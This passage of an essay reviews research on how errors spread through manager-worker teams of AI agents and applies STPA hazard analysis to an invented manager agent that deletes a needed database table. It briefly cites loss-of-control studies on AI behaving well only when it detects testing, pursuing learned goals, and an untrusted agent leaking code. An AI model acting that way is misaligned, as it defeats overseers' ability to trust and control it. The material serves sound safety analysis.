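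### What managers do with workers' errors

Several experiments suggest that a manager stops some of its workers' mistakes. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of language model, task set and team arrangement, giving every arrangement the same tools and computing budget. The tests covered six task sets and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5-nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They estimate that teams of agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a manager amplified them 4.4 times. They attribute the difference to the manager checking the workers' results before combining them.

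These two figures are less dramatic than they sound. They estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on how many tokens the agents used. The teams' task failure rate was about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The separate workers were also a weak baseline, because a program joined their answers together without comparing them. The researchers did not plant an error in the manager or anywhere else.

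A manager can also add mistakes of its own. Using a manager and workers instead of a single agent raised the average score on financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, but halved it, from 56.8 to 28.2 per cent, on tasks that involve crafting objects in Minecraft. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. Under a manager, one worker researched the recipe, another checked materials that every agent could already see, and only the third did anything necessary. The manager had divided the work badly, and all three workers followed its plan. Teams without a manager also did worse than a single agent on these tasks, so the manager was not the only cause of the lower scores.

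*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for having a manager check the workers' output. Suppose n workers do separate parts of a job, each gets its part wrong with probability p, and any uncaught mistake spoils the whole job. Without a check, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a manager catches a share d of the mistakes, this falls to 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

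The calculation covers only errors from below. We can add the manager's own by supposing that with probability q it makes a mistake in the plan that no worker catches. For five workers who each err 10 per cent of the time:

| Team | Chance that the job fails |
|---|---|
| No check on the workers | 41% |
| Manager catches three quarters of their mistakes and makes none | 12% |
| Manager catches three quarters and gets the plan wrong 10% of the time | 21% |
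| Manager catches all of them and gets the plan wrong 10% of the time | 10% |

In this example, the team does much better with a manager than without one, but the manager's own mistakes cause a large share of the remaining failures. In the last row, the manager's mistakes cause every failure, and better checking of workers does not reduce them.

### When the fault moves up the hierarchy

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested errors in manager agents and in worker agents, although most of their runs tested only one of the two. They made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its role description to make it produce hard-to-spot mistakes or by inserting mistakes into its messages. They tested six multi-agent systems on programming, arithmetic, translation and text grading, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

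Hierarchical systems lost the least performance, about 5.5 per cent on average, compared with 10.5 per cent for systems of equals and 23.7 per cent for one-way chains. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchical systems, 12.1 and 9.2 per cent for the two ways of introducing errors, but they still lost the least. In all these runs the faulty agent was a worker, such as the programmer or a debater. The researchers think hierarchy helped because an agent at the top saw several answers to the same problem and could pick out the bad one.

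In a smaller test they made the agent that gives the instructions faulty instead, and measured the scores on programming problems:

| System | Fault in the agent that gives instructions | Fault in the agent that writes the code |
|---|---|---|
| Camel | 25.3 | 29.3 |
| MetaGPT | 22.0 | 26.8 |

In both systems, the fault did more damage when it was in a higher-level agent. But the differences, 4.0 and 4.8 points, amount to only seven or eight of the 164 programming problems and could plausibly be due to chance. Also, neither system had a manager with many workers. Camel has two agents, one instructing the other, and MetaGPT is a chain of five. The results point in the same direction as Xie's but are much weaker evidence.

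In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) put the same error either in the task text that all the agents share or in one agent's input. They tested three of Alibaba's Qwen models in six team arrangements that answered questions from several documents. An error in the shared text lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while an error in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. Teams using the most accurate model still lost 21 to 33 points to an error in the shared text, so the most accurate model was not the safest.

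The shared text resembles a standing instruction more than a manager's message, because no agent on the team wrote it and the manager reads it too. The comparison still measures how much an error's effect depends on the number of agents that read it, when its content stays the same. It also shows why a team's ability to absorb one agent's mistake doesn't reliably predict how well it will handle a mistake in the shared text.

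### A hierarchy that did badly

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a result in *When Messages Go Wrong* that seems to contradict Huang's ranking. They deliberately dropped, delayed or damaged messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs, using three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B) on 100 tasks in online shopping, website administration, forum use, software repair and office work. Under these faults, the arrangement they call flat completed 53.0 per cent of its tasks, compared with 3.3 per cent for a one-way sequence and 3.2 per cent for a hierarchy.

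The names "flat" and "hierarchy" are misleading here. The flat arrangement kept the full sequence of planner, worker, verifier and deciding agent, and added a second route that sent the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent. The hierarchy was a supervisor with one worker and had only one route. The sequence without a supervisor did as badly as the hierarchy, so the gap between the flat arrangement and the hierarchy mainly reflects the value of the second route. Huang's hierarchies did well because the top agent could compare several answers, which a supervisor with a single source of evidence cannot do.

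The second route helped only with faults that occurred after the two routes split. When the worker's evidence failed to arrive by the main route, the flat arrangement had a success rate about 66 percentage points higher than the others. When the fault occurred earlier, in a request or in the result of an action, the difference was less than one point because both routes carried the same loss. A mistake in a manager's plan occurs even earlier than the faults in requests and action results.

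Zhou and colleagues excluded faults in the controller's first dispatch, the message that hands the task to the first agent, because such a fault can stop the work from starting. That reason applies when the message never arrives, but the work would still start if the message contained a false statement, which is the fault that matters most here.

A follow-up study of 1,098 runs tested ways to repair the damage, including a check that rejects incomplete or inconsistent evidence and fetches it again. In one comparison, the sequence failed in all 18 runs without protection and succeeded in all 18 with it. When the fault also affected the refetched evidence, all 18 runs failed despite the protection. Extra copies and repeated requests helped only if one of them came from a source the fault had not reached. The same limit applied at Amazon Web Services, where all three Enactors depended on one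 deleted plan.

### Why workers seldom object

Whether a worker notices and reports a false claim from its manager depends partly on how readily it defers. In Huang's test of Camel, the agent that followed instructions had trouble recognising bad ones, which the researchers attribute to its role being only to follow. Similarly, Lin saw worker agents at Cursor carry out weak instructions without objecting.

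Language models also give too much weight to confident statements, whoever makes them. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that noticed a bug in a piece of code but approved the unchanged code after they added a comment claiming the bug had been fixed. They found that misleading comments of this kind could fool all six systems, even though the agents could read the code themselves.

Workers may be able to catch more than they report. In one test, the researchers added a line to each agent's role description that allowed it to challenge what others sent. The system was a chain of three agents that analyse a problem, write code and test it, with a faulty coder. Its scores on the programming problems were:

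| Faults | No change | Agents may challenge one another | An extra agent inspects every message | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder's role description rewritten | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Mistakes inserted into the coder's messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Rewording the instructions to let agents challenge each other's work recovered most of the loss, so the other agents evidently could find many of the faults. The same permission lowered performance by 1.6 points when there was no fault, perhaps because agents sometimes challenged correct work. But the fault was in the coder, whose output the next agent can test by running it. An agent asked to challenge its manager's account of a database it has never seen has less evidence to work with. Huang's test therefore shows that permission to object helps between colleagues, but not how much it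 helps against a manager.

Glaring errors were easier to catch. In three of the six systems, scores rose when the researchers increased the share of wrong lines in each faulty message from 40 to 60 per cent, because the other agents then noticed the errors and asked for a correction. Mistakes in grammar did less damage than mistakes in meaning. In some cases an obvious error improved the result, because the request to fix it led the coder to repair an older fault nearby. A plausible false statement in a plan lacks these obvious signs of error.

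### Mistakes that the whole team shares

An obedient worker might still object to a claim it knows is false, but not if it would have made the same mistake itself. Such shared mistakes are likely when the manager and the workers run on the same model. Huang, Kim and Yu all built most or all of their teams this way, as did Anthropic in its shop, where both agents missed the law on onions.

The planted errors in these experiments differ from mistakes a manager makes on its own. The researchers chose the false claim, so the model had no built-in tendency to believe it, and a worker that checked might have found the truth. A manager's own mistakes come from the same training as the workers' judgment. The experiments therefore test whether workers defer, and they probably understate how often a team would miss a mistake its model tends to make.

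Agents that share one model can also fail to disagree. Huang and colleagues found that agents debating each other sometimes got stuck repeating the same points, which they attributed to the shared model. Inserting a deliberate error introduced a different opinion, which broke the loop and raised scores in some tasks, by up to 12.1 per cent in grading texts.

The formula for a checking manager assumes that the workers' errors are independent and that the manager catches the same share of each. If the manager tends to miss the mistakes its workers tend to make, its detection rate d is lowest for the most common errors. Its check then adds little, as with the three checkers who shared a briefing.

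Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score how much each agent's output had worsened. They tested it against the average verdict of two models from other companies, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Those two models agreed closely on factual errors, with a concordance of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement), and less closely on invented content, at 0.75. Agreement between models from different companies is somewhat reassuring, but it can also arise when both make the same mistake. Checking for that would require a comparison with human judges.

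There is little evidence on whether switching to a different model helps. In Zhou's experiment, changing the whole team's model rescued only 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of failed runs. This result is weak evidence about shared mistakes, because most of those failures came from missing or damaged information, and no model can supply a fact it never received. None of these experiments planted an error in a manager and then compared workers built on the manager's model with workers built on a different one.

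### Silent failures and the search for a source

The same experiments give some evidence on how visible an error is. Zhou and colleagues had complete records of detection for 8,335 failed runs. In 20.7 per cent of them the failure was silent, meaning that no agent rejected the message or stopped when the fault occurred, and the task failed later. The share depended heavily on the kind of fault:

| Fault in a message | Share of failures that were silent |
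|---|---|
| Part of the content missing, but the message still readable | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Evidence never delivered, or delivered too late | 0% |

An agent can tell that something is wrong when an expected message never arrives, but it has no reason to stop when a well-formed message arrives with a fact missing. In one run, a verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer happened to be correct, and the run counted as a failure only because the task required evidence. Some silent failures therefore involved missing evidence rather than wrong answers.

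The second route in the flat arrangement removed many failures, but the number of silent failures per run barely changed. Silent failures therefore rose from 18.1 per cent of all failures in the hierarchy to 51.6 per cent in the flat arrangement. A company that adds redundancy may see far fewer failures, but the ones that remain may be harder to notice.

Yu and colleagues tried to predict how far an error would spread and to trace the damage back to its source. They ran the same task with and without an error and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. From many such pairs of runs, they estimated how strongly each agent passes errors on. They then multiplied these estimates along each route that messages take. For example, if one agent passes on half of an error and the next passes on 80 per cent of what it receives, 40 per cent reaches the end. Where several routes meet,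 they added the contributions.

The method ranked the conditions well. Averaged over the three models, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured damage (1 is a perfect ordering), compared with 0.47 for a direct estimate that ignored the steps in between. It predicted the size of the damage much less well, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct estimate. Across ten subjects, from the Roman Empire to machine learning, the rank correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93.

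The researchers disabled one agent's function and tested two ways of identifying the faulty agent. Picking the agent whose output had changed most was right 43 per cent of the time. Subtracting the part of each agent's decline that came from the agents above it raised this to 77 per cent and cut false alarms from 23 to 5 per cent. The first method often picks an agent whose only problem was passed down from an agent above it.

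The better method needs a healthy run of the same task for comparison. Engineers who suspect a recent change can often produce one by running the earlier version. If the manager's plan contained the false statement from the start, there may be no healthy run.

### What short tasks leave out

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how far errors spread. The planted errors were relevant to the task, so they could do harm almost at once, and the teams finished within a few rounds. No experiment planted a claim like the false line about the database table, which was harmless until a rare task depended on it. Zhou recorded whether anyone noticed a fault when it happened, but did not measure how long a person would take to find the cause. The prediction that errors at the top surface later still rests on evidence from accidents and incidents.

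The teams were also small. Xie's star-shaped teams had three workers, so the square-root rule for larger teams comes only from the theoretical model, and nobody has checked it with 25 workers under one manager, or with 500. The language models tested range from GPT-3.5, which is several years old, to recent ones, and newer workers may question their managers more or follow them more faithfully.

A direct test would put one false line, affecting about one task in several thousand, in a manager agent's plan for hundreds of workers. For comparison, the researchers would put the same line in a single worker's instructions. They would let the system run for weeks and have engineers who did not know about the false line diagnose the problem. At both levels, they would measure how far the error spread, how long it took to first cause harm and how long it took to diagnose.

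## Hazard analysis of AI controllers and the safeguards it suggests

People found most of the flaws described so far only after harm had begun. Engineers use hazard analysis to look for such flaws earlier, by working out how a system could cause harm. Older methods focus mostly on which parts might break. STPA, which Leveson based on STAMP, also covers accidents in which every part works as designed.

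Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook on the method gives an example from Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Although no device failed, the devices disabled the cars when the ferries moved, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

### The four steps of STPA

1. Define what the analysis should prevent. Analysts list the losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned consider unacceptable, such as deaths, a leak of private data or a ruined reputation. They then list the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that, in the worst surrounding conditions, will lead to a loss. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint that the system must meet.
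2. Draw the control structure, with commands running down and feedback running up.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions. These are commands that, in a particular context and the worst conditions, will lead to a hazard. Failing to give a necessary command also counts.
4. Write loss scenarios. Each one explains why a controller would give an unsafe command, or why a safe command would have the wrong effect.

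Leveson and Thomas separate hazards from losses because engineers control only part of what leads to a loss. The designers of a nuclear plant can't control the direction of the wind, but they can prevent the plant from releasing radioactive material.

### The database story as a worked example

The following analysis is invented. It applies the four steps to the manager agent that tells 500 workers a table is unused, although the billing program reads it every night.

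The loss is that customers do not get correct bills. The hazard is that data a running program needs is missing from the company's systems. This wording is broad because "a worker deletes the billing table" would leave out other routes to the same harm, such as renaming the table.

Missing data does no harm if someone restores it before the program next runs, but STPA assumes the worst conditions, in which the billing run starts first. The company's backups don't remove the hazard either, because Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to assume that existing safeguards may fail. The hazard gives two constraints:

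- Data that a running program needs must stay available.
- If such data goes missing, the company must notice and restore it before the program next runs.

In the control structure, the company's engineers give the clean-up task to the manager agent. The manager writes the plan and gives workers permission to delete tables, and the workers change the code and the databases. Workers report finished tasks to the manager, which reports progress to the engineers. The database keeps a log of every program that reads each table, but no person or agent in the diagram receives it. Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the structure is sometimes enough to expose a gap like this, where a controller gives commands without the feedback it needs to choose them safely.

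A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the manager's permission to delete a table, they look like this:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The manager does not permit the deletion of a table of customer records that the law requires the company to erase |
| Given when unsafe | The manager permits the deletion of a table that the billing program reads every night |
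| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The manager permits the deletion of an old table before workers have copied its contents to the new one |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The permission stays in force after a new program has started to read the table |

The customer records example does not lead to the hazard of missing data. Leveson and Thomas treat such a mismatch as a sign that the analysts may have overlooked a hazard. Here, the analysts would add the hazard that the company keeps data it must erase.

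Each entry describes the real situation and leaves out what the manager believes. Those beliefs belong in the loss scenarios, because they are only one possible reason for an unsafe command. Reversing an entry gives a rule for the manager, for example that it must not allow a table to be deleted while a running program is reading it. The loss scenarios describe how the manager could break that rule.

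The manager looks for unused tables by searching the company's code for their names. The billing program assembles its table's name from several pieces while it runs, so the full name never appears in the code and the search finds nothing. The database's log shows nightly reads, but the manager does not receive the log. Its process model is therefore flawed, and it concludes that the table is unused and permits its deletion. A worker deletes the table on Wednesday afternoon, and the billing run fails that night.

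The engineers set a flawed goal. They assume that more than half of the tables are unused, and tell the manager to halve the number by Friday. By Thursday the workers have deleted every unused table, but the number is still too high. The manager has the log and knows that the billing program reads one of the remaining tables. It permits that table's deletion anyway, because its instructions cover only the number of tables, not the programs that use them. The billing run fails that night.

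Sending the log to the manager would prevent the loss in the first scenario but not in the second. In the second, the engineers need to add a condition to the target that no running program may lose its data, and the manager needs a way to report that it cannot meet both the target and the condition. The analysts also trace the second scenario to the level above the manager, where the engineers had a false belief about how many tables were unused.

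A loss can also follow a safe command. The manager might correctly permit the deletion of a table named "bills_old", but a worker might then delete "bills" instead.

### What published analyses of AI have covered

Researchers have applied STPA to AI systems several times, but mostly with people as the controllers. The December 2025 paper *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* provides a table of causes that safety staff can use as prompts. It covers a person or team in charge of a system that contains AI, and describes six ways in which their process model can be wrong:

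- They think that training rewarded the behaviour they wanted, but it rewarded something slightly different.
- They think the AI pursues the goal it was trained on, but it learned another one.
- They trust tests in which the AI behaved well only because it recognised that it was under test.
- They underestimate what the AI can do.
- They overestimate what the AI can do, and rely on it for work beyond its abilities.
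- They do not notice that conditions have changed since its training.

This list does not include a manager agent's false belief about a database, because the researchers left out automated controllers. They also left out the levels of management above the person in charge, and say they have not yet fully addressed systems of several agents. Their table is therefore most useful for the engineers who supervise a manager agent, and gives little information about how the agent's own mistakes reach its workers.

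Mylius (2025) included AI agents among the controllers in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. He analysed an AI company that does its own research using an agent it does not fully trust, and looked for ways the agent could leak the company's code. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for this arrangement.

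Mylius found causes that the sketch had not made explicit. In one scenario, staff detect a leak but delay shutting the agent down because they are under pressure to finish important research and wrongly believe closer monitoring will be enough. In another, a command to clear the agent's memory fails, and the system receives no signal of the failure. The comparison is an easy test of the method, since the sketch was not meant to be complete, and Mylius says other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

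At the time, he found that AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic way of finding hazards. The June 2026 paper *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* covers similar ground for a fictional company that its researchers built from public documents. The company designed its safeguards for a weaker model than the one it is running, a mismatch that comes from a flawed process model at a very high level.

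The paper combines STPA with a method for studying how ordinary variations in work can add up to an accident. The analysis points to the company's policy staff, whose rules govern the developers, the coding agent, the review of its code and the monitoring of its behaviour. If those rules gradually loosen, control over all four weakens at once. A new AI model can cause the same problem suddenly, because the company set its alarms for the old one. The paper does not show that this has happened at any real company, which would require internal records.

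The best evidence that STPA finds real faults comes from ordinary software. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. According to Google's account, the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if the company had done it earlier, but this is a judgement in hindsight by people who favoured the method. Leveson and Thomas, who helped develop STPA, claim that in many comparisons it found everything the older methods found, plus further causes, at lower cost. They cite workshop presentations instead of giving figures.

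### Limiting the reach of a new rule

In a staged release, a company gives a new rule to a few workers first, then to the rest if nothing goes wrong. The stages must cover everything the workers act on, including data such as the policy record that Google sent to every region at once.

The benefit depends on how the rule fails. Suppose a rule at the invented company with 500 agents makes any agent that has it fail every task, and staff need an hour to withdraw it. About 420 tasks fail in that hour if all the agents have the rule, and about 42 fail if only 50 have it.

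Staging helps much less when the rise in errors is small. For the rule that raises the failure rate from 1 to 1.1 per cent, 50 agents would need about 89 days to complete enough tasks for the rise to be clear, compared with 9 days for all 500. Either way, there would be about 90 extra failures by then. A fault that appears once in 100,000 tasks would take 100 days on average to appear among the 50 agents, and most companies would have finished the release by then.

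When a fault gets through, the company needs to withdraw the rule from every worker at once, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, even though this also removes any improvements in the same release.

Withdrawal also requires someone with the authority to order it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* reports that AI companies' public documents name a controller who may temporarily extend a model's use before an audit, but nobody who may reduce it. The companies may have such a person internally. The paper also describes how a shutdown can come too late because the warning reaches staff slowly or the decision takes too long.

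People may hesitate to shut down an AI even when they have the authority to do so. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* lists dependence on the AI as a reason, since a shutdown may cost revenue, interrupt an essential service or embarrass those who invested in it. Companies can reduce this pressure by agreeing in advance on the conditions under which they will withdraw the AI.

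Finally, the company has to check that the withdrawal worked. Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw in which a controller assumes that its earlier commands took effect. In the database story, engineers could correct the plan and then search all 500 workers' instructions for the false line. Otherwise, a worker with an old copy might delete the restored table again.

### Finding a flaw that all the workers share

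Pooled records let a company see patterns that no worker can see alone. They are most useful if each record includes the version of the instructions the worker followed, so that engineers can look for what the failed tasks had in common.

A comparison between workers needs a group without the flaw, which the company can provide by keeping some workers on the old instructions. To detect a rise of d between two groups that complete n₁ and n₂ tasks, it needs

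9p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = d²

where p is the normal failure rate, as in the earlier formula. With 250 agents on each set of instructions, the rise from 1 to 1.1 per cent takes about 36 days to detect. With only 50 on the old instructions, it takes about 99 days. The price of the comparison is that many workers go without the new rule for weeks, including when it is an improvement.

Pooled records can also expose private data or weak points in a company's security. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* recommends that AI developers publish summary figures and show the full data to an auditor in confidence. Useful figures would include the time between an alarm and the response, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules.

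A company will not discover a flawed goal, however many records it keeps, if it measures success by that goal, as the evaluators of the health-care score did. It therefore needs at least one measure that is not based on the controller's target.

Leveson and Thomas suggest choosing feedback signals by starting from a controller's responsibility, identifying the information the controller needs to fulfil it, and then finding a signal that would provide that information. An aircraft's brake controller, for example, must detect when the aircraft is skidding. Wheel speed alone can be misleading, because a locked wheel reads zero while the aircraft is still moving, so the handbook's example also uses a unit that senses the motion of the aircraft itself.

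For a manager agent told to reduce the number of tables, an independent measure might be the number of programs that fail each night. Such measures are often slower or more expensive than the controller's own. They also stop being independent if the company later rewards the agent for improving them.

Some process models become false over time, like the one at Moerdijk. To guard against this, a company can record each important assumption with its evidence and a date or event that requires a new check. The manager's plan might state that the database's log showed no reads of a table in the 90 days before 1 March, and that someone must check again whenever a new program goes into use. For a company's monitoring staff, the event might be the arrival of a new AI model.

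Checking takes more work as the number of assumptions grows, and people can record only the assumptions they know they are making. A review may even reduce safety. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* warns that organisations may relax a safety rule because no accident has happened, when the rule itself or luck may be the reason. Reviewers should look for new evidence that the assumption is true, since a year without accidents is not enough.

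### Checks by workers and by independent checkers

A line from a manager to a worker in an STPA diagram doesn't mean the worker will obey. Leveson and Thomas add that designers may not want every command obeyed. Pilots, for example, can disobey air traffic control when flight safety requires it.

A worker agent needs the same freedom to object, its own source of evidence, such as the database's log, and somewhere to report its objection. Being allowed to object helped the teams that Huang and colleagues tested, but it had a small downside when nothing was wrong.

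A worker that can refuse orders may also refuse good ones. A company could reduce this problem by requiring a check only before actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data. The check does not help when the worker makes the same mistake as its manager.

A separate checker can help if it uses a different model or, better, a different kind of evidence. A second model that reads the same plan may accept the false line as the first did, but a short program that searches the database's log can't share that error. What the checker reads first may also matter. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its code tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

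Xie and colleagues measured the effect of a checker that inspects messages between agents. It splits each message into single claims, screens them, and verifies some against a store of reference facts. It then blocks the false claims or rolls back the work that used them, without changing which agents communicate with each other.

The researchers planted false claims in three agent frameworks, some plainly and some disguised as compliance or security messages. They ran the checker in three modes, from Speed to Strict, and compared it with other defences:

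| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, a simpler method | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Checker, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Checker, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Checker, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail, which monitors agents | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
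| CFG, which controls who acts next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

Speed mode produced most of the gain and used about two thirds more tokens than Reflection. Strict used nearly three times as many tokens as Speed and protected another 5 per cent of results. The methods that monitored agents or controlled their order often kept the false claim out but seldom produced a usable result, so counting only errors would have made them look much better than they were.

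Xie's team also removed parts of the checker one at a time. Detecting a false claim was of little use unless something then removed it. Without the part that blocks claims and rolls back work, only 3.1 per cent of final results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2 per cent with no defence. The weakened checker still used almost five times as many tokens as the system with no defence.

These results come from short tasks, and the researchers chose the claims and built the store of reference facts themselves. A company can't expect the same protection if its reference facts are incomplete or come from the manager whose plan it wants to check. The protection was also uneven, and in one framework even the Strict mode kept out only 76.7 per cent of claims disguised as security messages.

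### What STPA can't supply and what the checks cost

STPA depends on the analysts' imagination. Leveson and Thomas say that their four kinds of unsafe control action are provably complete, but this covers only the commands in the analysts' diagram and does not guarantee that they will think of everything that could cause an unsafe one. The researchers who studied the invented AI company acknowledge that other analysts would probably have drawn a different structure and found different hazards. They also used a language model to suggest scenarios, and warn that this may have skewed which ones they considered.

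The database example suggests that this weakness is smaller for missing feedback than for other causes. An analyst might never guess that the billing program builds the table's name as it runs, but the diagram alone shows that the manager decides which tables to delete without seeing what reads them. Connecting the log would prevent the loss whatever caused the manager's mistake.

The method also provides no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that people are bad at estimating the chances of rare events. They report that engineers on real projects have wrongly dismissed plausible hazards as extremely unlikely. Mylius adds that there is little data on serious AI accidents. He instead proposes tracing each scenario to the loss it could cause and dealing with the worst losses first. This ranks scenarios by severity, but it doesn't show whether a particular check is worth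 its cost to a company.

Companies can partly fill this gap for AI controllers, because they can run the same agent many times. Engineers could run the manager agent 1,000 times on a copy of the company's systems and count the plans that wrongly list a table as unused. If no plan made this mistake, the true rate would probably be below 0.3 per cent. A copy may lack the unusual conditions that cause trouble in real use, so this test would measure common mistakes better than rare ones.

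Every safeguard takes time or money, and companies that use agents often want speed, as Cursor did when it dropped its inspecting agent. How much time or money a check takes depends greatly on where it happens. If a plan contains 200 factual statements, checking them once before release takes 200 checks, while having each of 500 workers check its own copy takes 100,000. A mistake in a manager's plan does more harm because it reaches many workers, and checking the plan once is more worthwhile for the same reason.

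AI managers may be safer than human ones in one respect, because they write down more. After the helicopter shootdown, investigators had to question witnesses to learn who had believed what, whereas engineers can search a manager agent's written plan in seconds. They can also change one line and run the task again, as xAI and Anthropic did with their faulty instructions, which nobody can do with a general's beliefs. This should make failures faster to diagnose.

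The advantage is smaller for flaws that no one wrote down. A goal or habit that a model acquired in training, such as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, does not appear in its instructions. An agent's written reasons may also differ from what produced its behaviour. Errors can go unnoticed even in a complete log. The false statement that the billing table is unused looks like the true statements around it, so an engineer who reads the whole plan may miss it without the database's log for comparison.
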